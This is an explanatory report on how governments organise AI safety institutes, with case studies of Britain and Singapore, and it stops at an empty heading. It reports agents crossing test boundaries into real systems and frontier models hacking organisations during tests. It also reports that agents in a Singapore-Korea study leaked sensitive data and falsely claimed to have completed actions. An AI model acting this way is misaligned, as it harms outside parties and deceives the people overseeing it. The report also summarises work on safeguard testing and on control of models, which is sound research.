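# How governments house AI safety institutes: ministry institutes, designated research centres, distributed models and participation in the international network

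## What AI safety institutes do and the four ways of housing them

An AI safety institute is a technical body that evaluates advanced AI models and researches their risks. It either belongs to the state or is given its role by the state, and it usually has no power to regulate. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park AI safety summit, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. The first two have since been renamed. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

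Governments wanted their own testers because they otherwise largely had to take the developers' word. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) recounts that when testing models for dangerous abilities became much more common in late 2022 and early 2023, it happened inside the companies and at a few non-profit organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute made the case for outside testers in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* ("frontier" systems being the most capable general-purpose ones of the day). A tester with no stake in the product can check a company's claims, a second team finds weaknesses that the first one missed, and repeated tests show a government how fast abilities are growing. A good non-profit could do all of that, but the argument for a state body in particular is national security. To judge whether a model would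 help someone build a weapon, a tester needs to know how people make such weapons and who is trying to, and much of that is secret. The institute also thought the science too young for any test to certify a model as safe. An evaluation can find a danger, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that there is none.

Evaluation is the institutes' main work, and Araujo and colleagues sort the rest into research, standards and cooperation. The research is mostly practical and covers how to measure models' abilities and how to break and repair safeguards, the refusals and filters that stop a model from helping with something harmful. It also produces tools, such as Inspect, the testing software that the AI Security Institute released to the public in April 2024.

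Institutes also turn such methods into guidance for others through standards work. On 24 November 2026 the US centre released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) as a draft for public comment. "Uplift" is how much more people can do with an AI system than with existing tools such as internet search. "SI" stands for super intelligence, which has replaced "AI" in the centre's statement of its mandate, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and in 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Both belong to a ten-member international network of institutes, which met in Seoul in 2026 to work on common evaluation practice, according to the AI Security Institute.

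### One evaluation from start to finish

To test an unreleased model, an institute first needs an agreement with the developer, since access is voluntary in both Britain and the United States. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the US centre's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover tests before and after release and allow for work in classified settings. The British government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, all of which include commitments to work with the AI Security Institute. Institutes can test open-weight models without the developer's consent because anyone can download them. For example, the US centre at NIST assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released as an open-weight model in June 2026.

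The institute then prepares extensively before it tests the model. *Early lessons* describes British practice as resembling the preregistration of a clinical trial. Staff write down the risk they want to test for, the tasks, the scoring and the format of the results, and they review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report in advance. They do this because a developer with a launch date may leave little time for testing, and designing the test during that period would use up some of it.

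The access a developer gives matters as much as the tests. The AI Security Institute asks for both the public version of a model and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes the public version refuse harmful requests. It also wants to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further on particular tasks, and talk to the company's own testers. Having both versions lets testers separate what the model can do from how well its safeguards hold. American practice looks similar, as NIST says developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. To protect commercial secrets, the British institute gives each company and each pre-release exercise a code name and restricts access to people on a named list.

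The testing scheme that the British institute was piloting in 2024 starts with automated tests. Software puts large sets of questions and tasks to the model, and another model grades the answers against rubrics that experts wrote. Some tasks are hacking exercises in which the model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system, which makes success easy to score. This stage takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If it reveals a relevant jump over earlier models, people spend another one to two weeks tuning prompts by hand, devising new attacks on the safeguards and reading individual successes and failures. In the most serious cases, specialists probe the model for several weeks, sometimes with a human uplift study that compares people working with and without the model. The institute called the scheme an ideal that it was still working towards. It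 also acknowledged that it did not know how far quick tests could stand in for more intensive ones, and that if a quick test misses something, nobody runs the more intensive one.

Tests of agents, which are models that act on their own through software tools, can affect systems outside the test. The British institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs in late July 2026, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had crossed the boundaries of cyber tests and reached real systems. The institute identified no resulting harm.

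Institutes report their findings to the developer, ideally before release, so that the company can fix the weaknesses the testers found. The findings also inform government. In the United States, evaluators from several agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials that the centre convenes on AI and national security. The company still decides whether to release the model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the public assessment and the company's own assessment differ.

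Institutes can choose whether to publish their test results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed instance of four frontier models sabotaging safety research when they work as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. One of the four was a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute has also pooled two years of results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on models that remained unreleased, but the announcement of that number included no results.

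### The first wave, and how much of it remains

In October 2024, when Araujo and colleagues wrote, seven jurisdictions had something like an AI safety institute. They called the British, American and Japanese institutes a "first wave". All three were technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues saw the lack of powers as mostly an advantage, since a body that cannot forbid anything avoids a lot of procedure and political trouble. They treated the EU AI Office, which enforces a law, as a separate case, and thought they had too little information to say whether Singapore's centre fitted the pattern.

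AI safety institutes have kept their technical character. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the British institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

The safety mandate has changed more, above all in the United States, where safety is now one of the national centre's several jobs. The centre still leads tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its mandate from NIST now also includes assessing adversaries' systems, tracking the state of international competition, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

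Neither institute has acquired regulatory powers, though in Britain the question is open. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but would not rule out legislation, eWeek reported. In November the Commons committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps in British safeguards. It also wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, with the power to delay or prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. If Parliament followed that advice, the institute would continue to test models without regulatory powers, which the new regulator would hold instead.

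Araujo and colleagues also reported criticisms of the model, including that it overlaps with standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, which already have expertise and legitimacy. They replied that such bodies are slow and that a second institution working on the same danger adds protection. In the United States the overlap is partly internal to NIST, itself a standards agency. In Britain it has probably grown since 2024, when the institute still left standard-setting to the AI Standards Hub, a separate body led by the Alan Turing Institute. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute will now publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Institutes can also duplicate one another's work. Each was running much the same general tests, and Araujo and colleagues expected diminishing returns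 as more countries joined in. They suggested that newcomers specialise or that smaller countries share a regional institute.

Closeness to industry is the harder problem. An institute needs the companies' goodwill to see their unreleased models, and it hires from them. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from CEPA, an American think tank on European policy, says that recruiting from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories helped the British institute build trust with companies. A critic would see the same hiring as a route to capture, where a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to check. Critics also worry that voluntary testing makes governments less willing to adopt binding rules. Araujo and colleagues recommend openness and leaving enforcement to other agencies. That seems right, but it does little about a developer that can withdraw access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri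 (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that the British institute's operating model has been under threat for this reason.

### Four forms

Governments have housed this work in four ways, which differ in who employs the staff, who sets the priorities and who manages the relationship with developers.

| Form | Who employs the staff | Who sets the priorities | Who deals with developers | Example |
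|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry institute | A government department, as civil servants | The minister, through the department | The institute | United Kingdom |
| Designated research centre | An existing university or public research body | The centre, within the role and funding that a government agency gives it | The centre and the agency between them | Singapore |
| Distributed model | A small hub employs a core; other agencies employ many of the specialists | The hub's parent department, along with the agencies that lend people and facilities | The hub | United States |
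| Participation in the international network | An existing ministry or agency | The government at home; the members jointly for shared work | Mostly other members | Kenya |

Most institutes mix these models. The US centre has its own staff and answers to the commerce secretary, much as a ministry institute would. It is also distributed, because it leads only the unclassified evaluations and works with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies on the rest. It has also offered guest-researcher posts and collaborations with non-profits, in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Japan's institute belongs to an agency under the economy ministry, but Araujo and colleagues found that it planned to do no research and development of its own and to take in evaluations from partners abroad, which is close to how a small state would use the network.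 The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* reports that France gave the role to two existing bodies, a computer science institute and a metrology laboratory. Singapore has the clearest example of a designated research centre, but that centre also works with a ministry's agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority.

### Five yardsticks

The choice of form could mainly affect an institute's speed, depth, pay, coordination and independence. Speed is how long it takes to get from a government's decision to a working team, and then how long that team takes to turn to a new model or risk. Depth is how much access testers have to a model and how thoroughly they test it. With the least access, they question the version that customers use. With more, they work with material such as non-public tools and details of the safeguards, which the AI Security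 Institute says Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American institutes for one joint effort.

Pay means what an institute can offer a specialist compared with what a developer would offer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the British institute recruits well despite lower salaries than the private sector, so pay alone does not determine whether an institute can recruit. Coordination means whether findings and secret information reach the people who need them in other agencies and countries, and whether teams avoid duplicating each other's work.

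An institute's independence takes two forms. Independence from ministers means being free to choose what to test and to publish results that embarrass the government, while independence from developers means being free to examine what a company would rather not show and to report it without losing access to the next model. A university centre may be largely independent of ministers and still need a company's permission for all its interesting work. A ministry institute can be less independent of ministers but more independent of developers. Araujo and colleagues think that government status probably helped the institutes negotiate access, because a company that refused risked stronger enforcement later.

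The British case shows that influence and dependence can be closely linked. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham to brief him on the growing risks, and it published the letter the next day at his request. A legal right of access to models would make the institute less dependent on developers but would not change its relationship with the prime minister.

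## An institute inside a ministry: the United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023. Ministers first called it the Foundation Model Taskforce, after the large general-purpose models that many AI products run on, and its job was to concentrate the government's work on the most advanced of them. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and the AI Safety Institute soon afterwards, according to Araujo and colleagues. The Star traces the institute to a meeting Sunak held at 10 Downing Street that year with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak remembers them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them.

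Two people from those early months run the institute today. Henry de Zoete was the prime minister's adviser on AI until July 2024 and led the work to set up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. He became its director in August 2026, when Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Burnikell had been head of safety in the original taskforce and then deputy director of the institute's research unit, according to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*. The institute now refers to both men as its directors. Ollie Ilott led the institute until 2025, and Adam Beaumont then served as interim director. Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has since returned there.

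The institute has changed its name once and its department once. When it was renamed in February 2025, its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), also announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence. In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, broke up DSIT and gave responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The institute's website still described it as part of DSIT at the end of November.

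### How the form works

The institute is a directorate of DSIT, a division of the department with no separate legal existence. Its staff are civil servants, and its director works under the department's senior officials. It also has a chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and an advisory board that includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but a minister answers for it in Parliament. DSIT's annual report and accounts for 2025 to 2026 named only two parts of the department as functionally independent, the Government Office for Science and the Regulatory Horizons Council, and not the institute (DSIT, 2026). The institute could have been set up with more independence, since DSIT also funded bodies at arm's length, such as the research agency ARIA.

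The institute's money also came through DSIT. The department agreed its own funding each year with the Treasury and Parliament, and set aside £240 million of its research budget for the institute over the four years from 2026–27. Its top official, the permanent secretary, was also its accounting officer, the person who answers for how it spends public money. The institute therefore doesn't have to win its core funding from a research council or sell its services, but its money depends on decisions about a whole department. DSIT published these accounts on 14 July 2026, eight days before the government announced that it was breaking up the department. According to the fact sheet on the changes, the Cabinet Office took on the institute, but the fact sheet doesn't mention the institute's budget.

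The minister responsible is now Kanishka Narayan, who attends cabinet as minister of state for AI. He works across the Cabinet Office and the enlarged business department, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The Cabinet Office has also taken over AI strategy and public sector adoption of AI. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce, which drives the government's overall strategy from a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Ilott, the institute's former director, was appointed to lead it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Britain's institute is therefore still inside a ministry, but a different one that is much closer to the prime minister.

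The AI Security Institute researches both misuse and loss of control. On misuse, it studies how much AI systems help with cyberattacks and how well companies' safeguards hold up. On loss of control, it studies alignment (whether a system reliably behaves as its makers intend) and control (how people can oversee a system that is somewhat misaligned). It also tests whether models could do AI research on their own, copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. The institute lists two broader subjects, how AI could influence people's views and how society can become more resilient as critical sectors adopt AI. Policy, operations and strategy staff work alongside the researchers. The institute also has more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers.

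Much of the institute's connection to the rest of government comes through people who hold more than one job. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time roles for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her earlier roles gave the institute an unusually direct link to the prime minister, because the person in charge of its technical work could explain what that work meant.

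The institute's links to the security agencies are partly personal, as Beaumont's move from GCHQ and back shows, but they also involve joint work. In October 2026 Narayan assigned the institute to work with the culture department and the National Cyber Security Centre (the part of GCHQ that helps defend the country against cyberattacks) on ways to respond to and contain incidents caused by AI agents. The announcement followed several cases in which frontier models had hacked organisations during tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

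### What the staff have built

Inspect, the institute's testing software, is probably its most widely used product. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, including some in the United States. Two teams with the same software can rerun each other's tests and find out why their results differ. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute released its Engineering Playbook, which makes public more of the software behind its evaluations. A government team can give such tools away because it doesn't need to earn money from them.

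The institute released its first public analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. It covers more than 30 models that staff had tested since November 2023, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Most were large language models, and some were open-source. The report shows how quickly abilities are rising in fields such as hacking, chemistry and biology, but its pooled results are much less useful for judging how one company's model performed.

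The AI Security Institute's published research goes well beyond weapons and hacking. It ran large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people and published the results in *Science*. In June 2026 it released RealityTest, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when a user asks. The benchmark is based on how real users ask the question, in five languages and in both text and speech. The institute has also compared open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks, and found that the best recent open models were four to seven months behind.

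Emran Mian, DSIT's permanent secretary, wrote in the annual report that the institute was now the world's leading government capability for AI safety and security research. He cited the 30 or so models it had tested, its access agreements with the major developers, its more than 100 technical staff, the *Trends Report*, and Inspect's standing as an international reference point. These claims may all be true, but nearly all of them describe the institute's activity rather than its effects. Testing models does not necessarily make them safer or change government decisions.

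DSIT's main indicators included no other measure of the institute's effect. The department reported the institute's work under the heading "technology you can trust", where the only indicator was the share of adults who had recently come across potentially harmful content or behaviour online. Changes in that share would reveal little about frontier models. None of the ten principal risks on the department's register at the end of the year concerned such models or the loss of access to them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, which is closer to a measure of results. The number of those vulnerabilities that developers fixed would be a better measure.

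### The case for the form

The institute describes itself as a startup inside government, with the authority of the state and the expertise and agility of the private sector. The argument for this model is that a government needs one team that can test a model, understand the result and take it straight to someone who can act. If testers in a university centre found that an unreleased AI model could plan a serious cyberattack, they might have to go through their funding agency and then a department before a minister heard about it, and they would probably have to go through an official who couldn't judge the finding. Testers in a ministry can brief the minister themselves and ask the intelligence agencies whether anyone is likely to attempt such an attack.

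Money and computing power strengthen the case. The institute has long-term funding commitments and priority access to public computing facilities in which Britain is investing more than £1.5 billion. A small team on a yearly grant would struggle to plan alignment research that might take five years. Political backing should also help the institute deal with AI companies. Their chief executives already talk to the prime minister, and an institute he visibly supports is harder to ignore than a laboratory that writes to them on its own.

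That backing has survived a change of governing party. Sunak, a Conservative, founded the institute, and two Labour prime ministers, Keir Starmer and Burnham, have kept it. In November 2026 Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want independent evaluations of their models, according to 10 Downing Street. Olivia Shen, of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, told The Star that the institute had become a template for others. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, and say that Britain often helped to set them up.

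It is hard to know how much of the institute's success came from its structure. The institute also started early, had a prime minister who took a personal interest, and hired very good people. Another country could copy the structure without getting any of these advantages. Still, the structure probably helped with hiring, since a small technical team near the prime minister seems to have attracted some specialists who would not have moved to a regulator or a standards agency.

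### What a minister can change

The objection to housing an institute inside a ministry is that a minister who receives its findings directly can also redirect its work. Critics think this happened in February 2025. AI Now, a research institute that is often critical of the AI industry, read the new name and the defence partnership as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. It objected that these systems themselves threaten national security because they have cyber vulnerabilities. On this view, the UK institute had moved closer to the people who want the armed forces to use such models, when it ought to be asking whether that use is safe.

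According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, Beaumont's appointment later that year appeared to cement the institute's focus on national security and would probably strengthen its partnerships with the intelligence agencies. Beaumont said he wanted the institute to become a lasting authority on AI security.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, replied that the institute's work would stay the same under the new name. The later record mostly supports him. More than a year after the change, the institute still listed alignment, control, influence on people's views and societal resilience among its subjects, none of which is national security in the narrow sense. Mian still wrote of "safety and security" in July 2026. But a list of subjects doesn't show how many people work on each or which projects staff have dropped, so the work could have shifted considerably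 even though the list stayed the same.

The objection holds even if 2025 went well. DSIT needed no one else's authority to rename the institute and announce a new emphasis. A future minister who wanted the institute to stop publishing awkward findings, or to spend its time promoting British AI companies, could start in much the same way. Good staff could resign and newspapers could complain, which is some protection, but not the kind that a charter or a fixed term for the director would give.

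The July 2026 reorganisation is a second, larger example. According to Raconteur, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision to scrap DSIT "a big mistake" that would waste valuable time. Industry estimates put the delay at up to six months, and the Institute for Government, a think tank, has estimated that a new department costs at least £15 million upfront. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* also raises the concern that the government would pay less attention to AI safety without the department. Downing Street replied that spreading DSIT's functions across government would make technology an engine of economic growth.

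That reply is about industrial policy and doesn't really address the institute. A better defence is that after the change, the institute had a minister in cabinet and was closer to the prime minister. By October it was testing Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, so the move had not stopped its main work. But it spent the summer with a new department and a new director, and soon afterwards lost its full-time chief technology officer. Leung left that post for personal reasons, and nothing suggests that the reorganisation caused the other departures. Still, an institute with about 100 technical staff can't go through many reorganisations like this, and when it sits inside a ministry, the prime minister decides how often they happen.

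### Work beyond pre-release testing

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should rely less on seeing models before release. They wrote in November 2026, after the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers and access lapsed for 17 days. They argue that because the institute cannot compel any company to share a model, it should build up work that would remain valuable if access lapsed again.

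Cavanaugh and Camilleri would start with assurance, which means checking AI systems for the organisations that buy or run them. The government has estimated that the British assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. The institute could maintain Inspect as a common standard, so that new firms would not have to build their own testing software and could hire people who already knew Inspect. For uses such as power grids, where the government may insist on domestic firms, the institute could help write the requirements for assurance firms, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify those that met them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that all this goes beyond the institute's remit as a research body and would need a political decision.

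They also suggest that the institute study problems that nobody yet handles well. One is verification, which would let outsiders confirm that a developer is complying with rules or an agreement. Another is how to identify AI agents and trace what they have done. The institute would work on one or more of these with ARIA, which funds ambitious, high-risk research. Because it belongs to neither AI superpower, it could also act as an honest broker between them. The government seems receptive to work on verification, as Narayan said in October that Britain could develop it by building on its expertise in testing and chip design.

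They also warn that the institute must not overstretch its technical staff, who are its most critical asset. They say it should do what it alone can do, rather than become a funder of research or lead the spread of AI through the public sector. Both are realistic risks, because the institute already gives grants and its parent department has been in charge of public-sector AI since July. An official looking for someone to test a new chatbot for the benefits system now has 100 AI specialists in the same department.

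Cavanaugh and Camilleri's expectation that a shift away from pre-release testing will free some capacity looks optimistic. The institute has resumed testing the latest models, and within two months ministers also asked it to help contain rogue agents, draft international standards, evaluate models for companies and advise other countries. Each request is reasonable, but a team this size cannot do them all well. A body at arm's length could decline some of them by citing its charter, but a directorate of the Cabinet Office will find it much harder to refuse the prime minister. This may prove a more common problem for ministry institutes than a minister deliberately redirecting their work.

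### Japan and Australia

Japan's institute is one step further from ministers than Britain's. The government set it up under its Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, and placed it in the economy ministry's Information-technology Promotion Agency. The two institutes differ more in their work than in their place in government. Araujo and colleagues' 2024 comparison listed Japan's activities as evaluations and the development of standards, and Britain's as evaluations, research and international coordination. A government can therefore own its institute outright without building a research laboratory. That would suit a country that mainly wants its companies to have clear testing procedures, but it leaves the country dependent on other people's research when a new kind of risk appears.

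Australia has followed the British arrangement more closely by putting its new institute in its industry department. In May 2026 the British institute announced a deeper partnership with the Australian one. Australia can use methods and software that the British team took years to develop, but it will still have to find its own specialists and make its own arrangements with developers, nearly all of which are across the Pacific.

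## A designated research centre: Singapore

Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre, which had already been running at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) for almost two years. Josephine Teo, then minister for communications and information, launched the centre on 1 June 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. She announced that the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had appointed the university to set it up, according to EDB's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. IMDA is the government agency that develops Singapore's digital economy and regulates telecommunications and media.

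The centre's original work was to develop "trust technologies", such as methods for analysing data while keeping it private and tools for checking how an AI system performs. This had little to do with frontier models. IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022) lists four jobs for the centre: doing research, working with companies to turn research into products, running a "sandbox" where businesses could try out ways of sharing data, and training 100 specialists.

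### What changed in May 2024

IMDA designated the Digital Trust Centre as Singapore's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The designation seems to have changed nothing in law. In *About Trust Technologies*, IMDA describes it as additional work for the centre and mentions no new statute or legal powers. The centre stayed in the university and kept its earlier duties.

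The new duties were to address gaps in AI safety science, bring Singapore's researchers together, work with institutes abroad and give the government scientific advice on AI governance. IMDA named four research areas: testing methods, safe design and deployment of models, the risks of AI-generated content, and governance.

The funding did not visibly change either. Singapore AISI's *About Us* still lists the centre's funding as a S$50 million grant from IMDA and the National Research Foundation that began on 1 October 2022, and the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* gives the same sum and date.

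The often-quoted budget of S$10 million a year for the institute comes from dividing S$50 million by five years. The official pages give the total and a start date, but no annual amount. The five-year period comes from accounts of an earlier pledge. Mokhtar's *Singapore to invest $50 mil over next five years* reported that Teo had promised the money for "digital trust capabilities" before the centre existed, and Aw's *Singapore to invest in and grow digital trust capabilities* gives the same period. The annual figure therefore assumes that this is the same money and that the centre spends it evenly. The money also pays for all the centre's work, including privacy and digital identity, so the share for AI safety is unknown. It presumably excludes the salaries of the IMDA officials who work on AI safety. The institute's true annual cost could therefore be lower or higher than S$10 million.

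### Who does what

In practice the Singapore institute is a partnership between the centre and IMDA. The centre leads research and development. According to Singapore AISI, IMDA is the "overall government agency" for the institute, so it develops the basic policy and represents the institute to foreign governments and other institutes. IMDA also works with the centre on the technical side.

IMDA handles most relations with industry, mainly through AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit it launched in 2022. Companies use it to run technical tests on their own AI systems and show others the results. Ten companies tried an early version. Moonshot, a later tool, serves a similar purpose for large language models. An IMDA subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, works with companies on standards and tests. In 2025 the foundation and IMDA paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations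 using generative AI in fields such as finance and healthcare, according to The Korea Herald's *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025). The tests showed that risks often depended on the industry, language and use, so the testers needed help from people who knew the field.

All of this serves organisations that use AI, whereas the British institute mainly tests the models that developers make. Singapore AISI's *Our Work* lists improvements to AI Verify and Moonshot among the institute's activities. IMDA also consulted the institute, other government agencies and more than 20 companies before launching a kit in October 2026 to help companies test AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*.

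IMDA has most of the influence over priorities. It chose the university, provides part of the grant, set the four research areas and makes the policy that the research is supposed to inform. IMDA is under the Ministry of Digital Development and Information and, since February 2026, a National AI Council that the prime minister chairs, according to the Singapore government's *NAIS update*. The researchers can presumably choose their own questions within the four areas, but it is hard to tell from outside what happens when they and IMDA disagree about what to study.

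The state also represents the institute abroad. The ministry signed the cooperation arrangement with the EU AI Office, according to the European Commission's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024). Teo signed the institute's joint statement with its French counterpart in May 2025, according to The Korea Herald's *Singapore's MERaLiON, Southeast Asia's empathetic Large Language Model, Breaks New Ground* (2025). A foreign government that wants a commitment from Singapore therefore deals with a minister or an official, who can make one. This is an advantage over a university centre acting alone, but it leaves the centre with much less control over its foreign partnerships than its title suggests.

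### Testing agents for leaks

The institute mainly tests AI agents and how models behave in different languages and cultures. Its most detailed recent study, conducted with South Korea's institute, is *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). It examined whether an agent doing routine office work would leak sensitive information when nobody was trying to make it do so. Most earlier research had looked at deliberate attacks, such as hiding instructions in a document that the agent will read.

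Each institute wrote six tasks. In one of Singapore's, the agent has to arrange a second meeting with another company and email everyone a summary of the first. The notes also record that the agent's own company is considering suing the other for breach of contract. The agent should remind its three colleagues of this but not tell the two outsiders. In another task, it writes welcome emails to new employees using handover files that contain the previous employees' passwords and health information.

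The agent repeatedly reasoned about the next step, used a tool such as email or a database, and read the result. A second AI model played the user and gave short answers, so the agent had to ask for what it needed. Each institute built its own version of the tools and ran all 12 tasks. Three models, two closed and one open-weight, each attempted every task ten times in each version, for a total of 720 runs.

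Another copy of the model that played the user then judged the full record of each run. It answered narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email contained an access key, because a broad question about "sensitive information" would have left too much to its judgement. It scored correctness and safety separately. If the agent never sent the email, the judge marked the questions about its contents as not applicable, so that an agent could not look safe simply by failing at the task.

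None of the three models was fully correct and safe across all the tasks. On the Singaporean tasks in Singapore's version, the best model was both correct and safe in 58% of runs and the worst in 17%. The best model met every safety criterion in all 60 runs but completed only 35 of them correctly. On the Korean tasks, another model completed 71% of its scored runs correctly but only 21% both correctly and safely. A company that checked only whether the work was done would have missed the safety failures in about half of that model's scored runs.

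The comparison between the two versions may matter more to other institutes than any of these scores. On the same six Singaporean tasks, the best model's score fell from 58% to 35% in South Korea's version, although the institutes had agreed on the criteria and used the same model as judge. Its safety hardly changed, so the difference came from correctness. Sixty runs over six tasks is a small sample, but the gap is probably too large to be chance alone. A score from one institute's test therefore partly measures how that institute built the test. Baek and colleagues also read the records and found problems that the scores alone would not have shown. Some agents claimed to have done things they hadn't, some behaved as if they knew they were in a simulation, and the simulated user sometimes took over the agent's role.

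This research suits the institute's position because the researchers reached all the models through ordinary APIs and needed no confidential information. It does little to show whether an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon.

Much of the institute's other testing is similar. It worked with Canada's institute to study whether AI judges are consistent across languages, and it led the strand on fraud and leaks in a joint test by the international network, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). In 2026 it brought together people from 14 countries to try to make AI applications leak data in English and in regional languages. They found inconsistent security and weak protection in several languages, according to a summary on the web page for Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Such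 failures matter a great deal for Southeast Asia, but developers in San Francisco have less reason to look for them.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's best-known contribution to AI safety is a research agenda, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a meeting of scientists, officials and companies that the government hosted in April 2025. The agenda sorts safety research into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. *Strengthening global AI safety*, by IMDA officials, says the agenda reflects the priorities of more than 100 experts from 11 countries.

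After a second meeting in May 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They argue that the growing number of incidents shows that prevention alone is not enough, so societies also have to prepare for failures and misuse. The problems they consider most urgent include making open-weight models safe, designing tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and checking AI systems that supervise other AI systems. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task.

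The 14 members of the steering committee came from American, Canadian, Chinese and Singaporean institutions, among others. They included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. The contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. Such a group is unusual and would probably have been harder to assemble in Washington or Beijing. The idea behind it is that companies and countries that compete on AI can still share much of the research on managing its risks, because they lose little by sharing it.

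IMDA did most of the organising. It supplied four of the seven members of the 2026 secretariat and one member of the steering committee, and NTU supplied another committee member. Singapore's success as a convener is therefore mainly evidence for the value of an active government agency with good foreign contacts, and another country could designate a university centre without having any such success.

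The agreement also has limits. Its agenda covers a great many problems, and experts can agree on a long list more easily than on what to leave out. The agenda doesn't commit anyone to fund the work. Bengio and colleagues also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them, but a research agenda can't supply those incentives.

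### The case for designation

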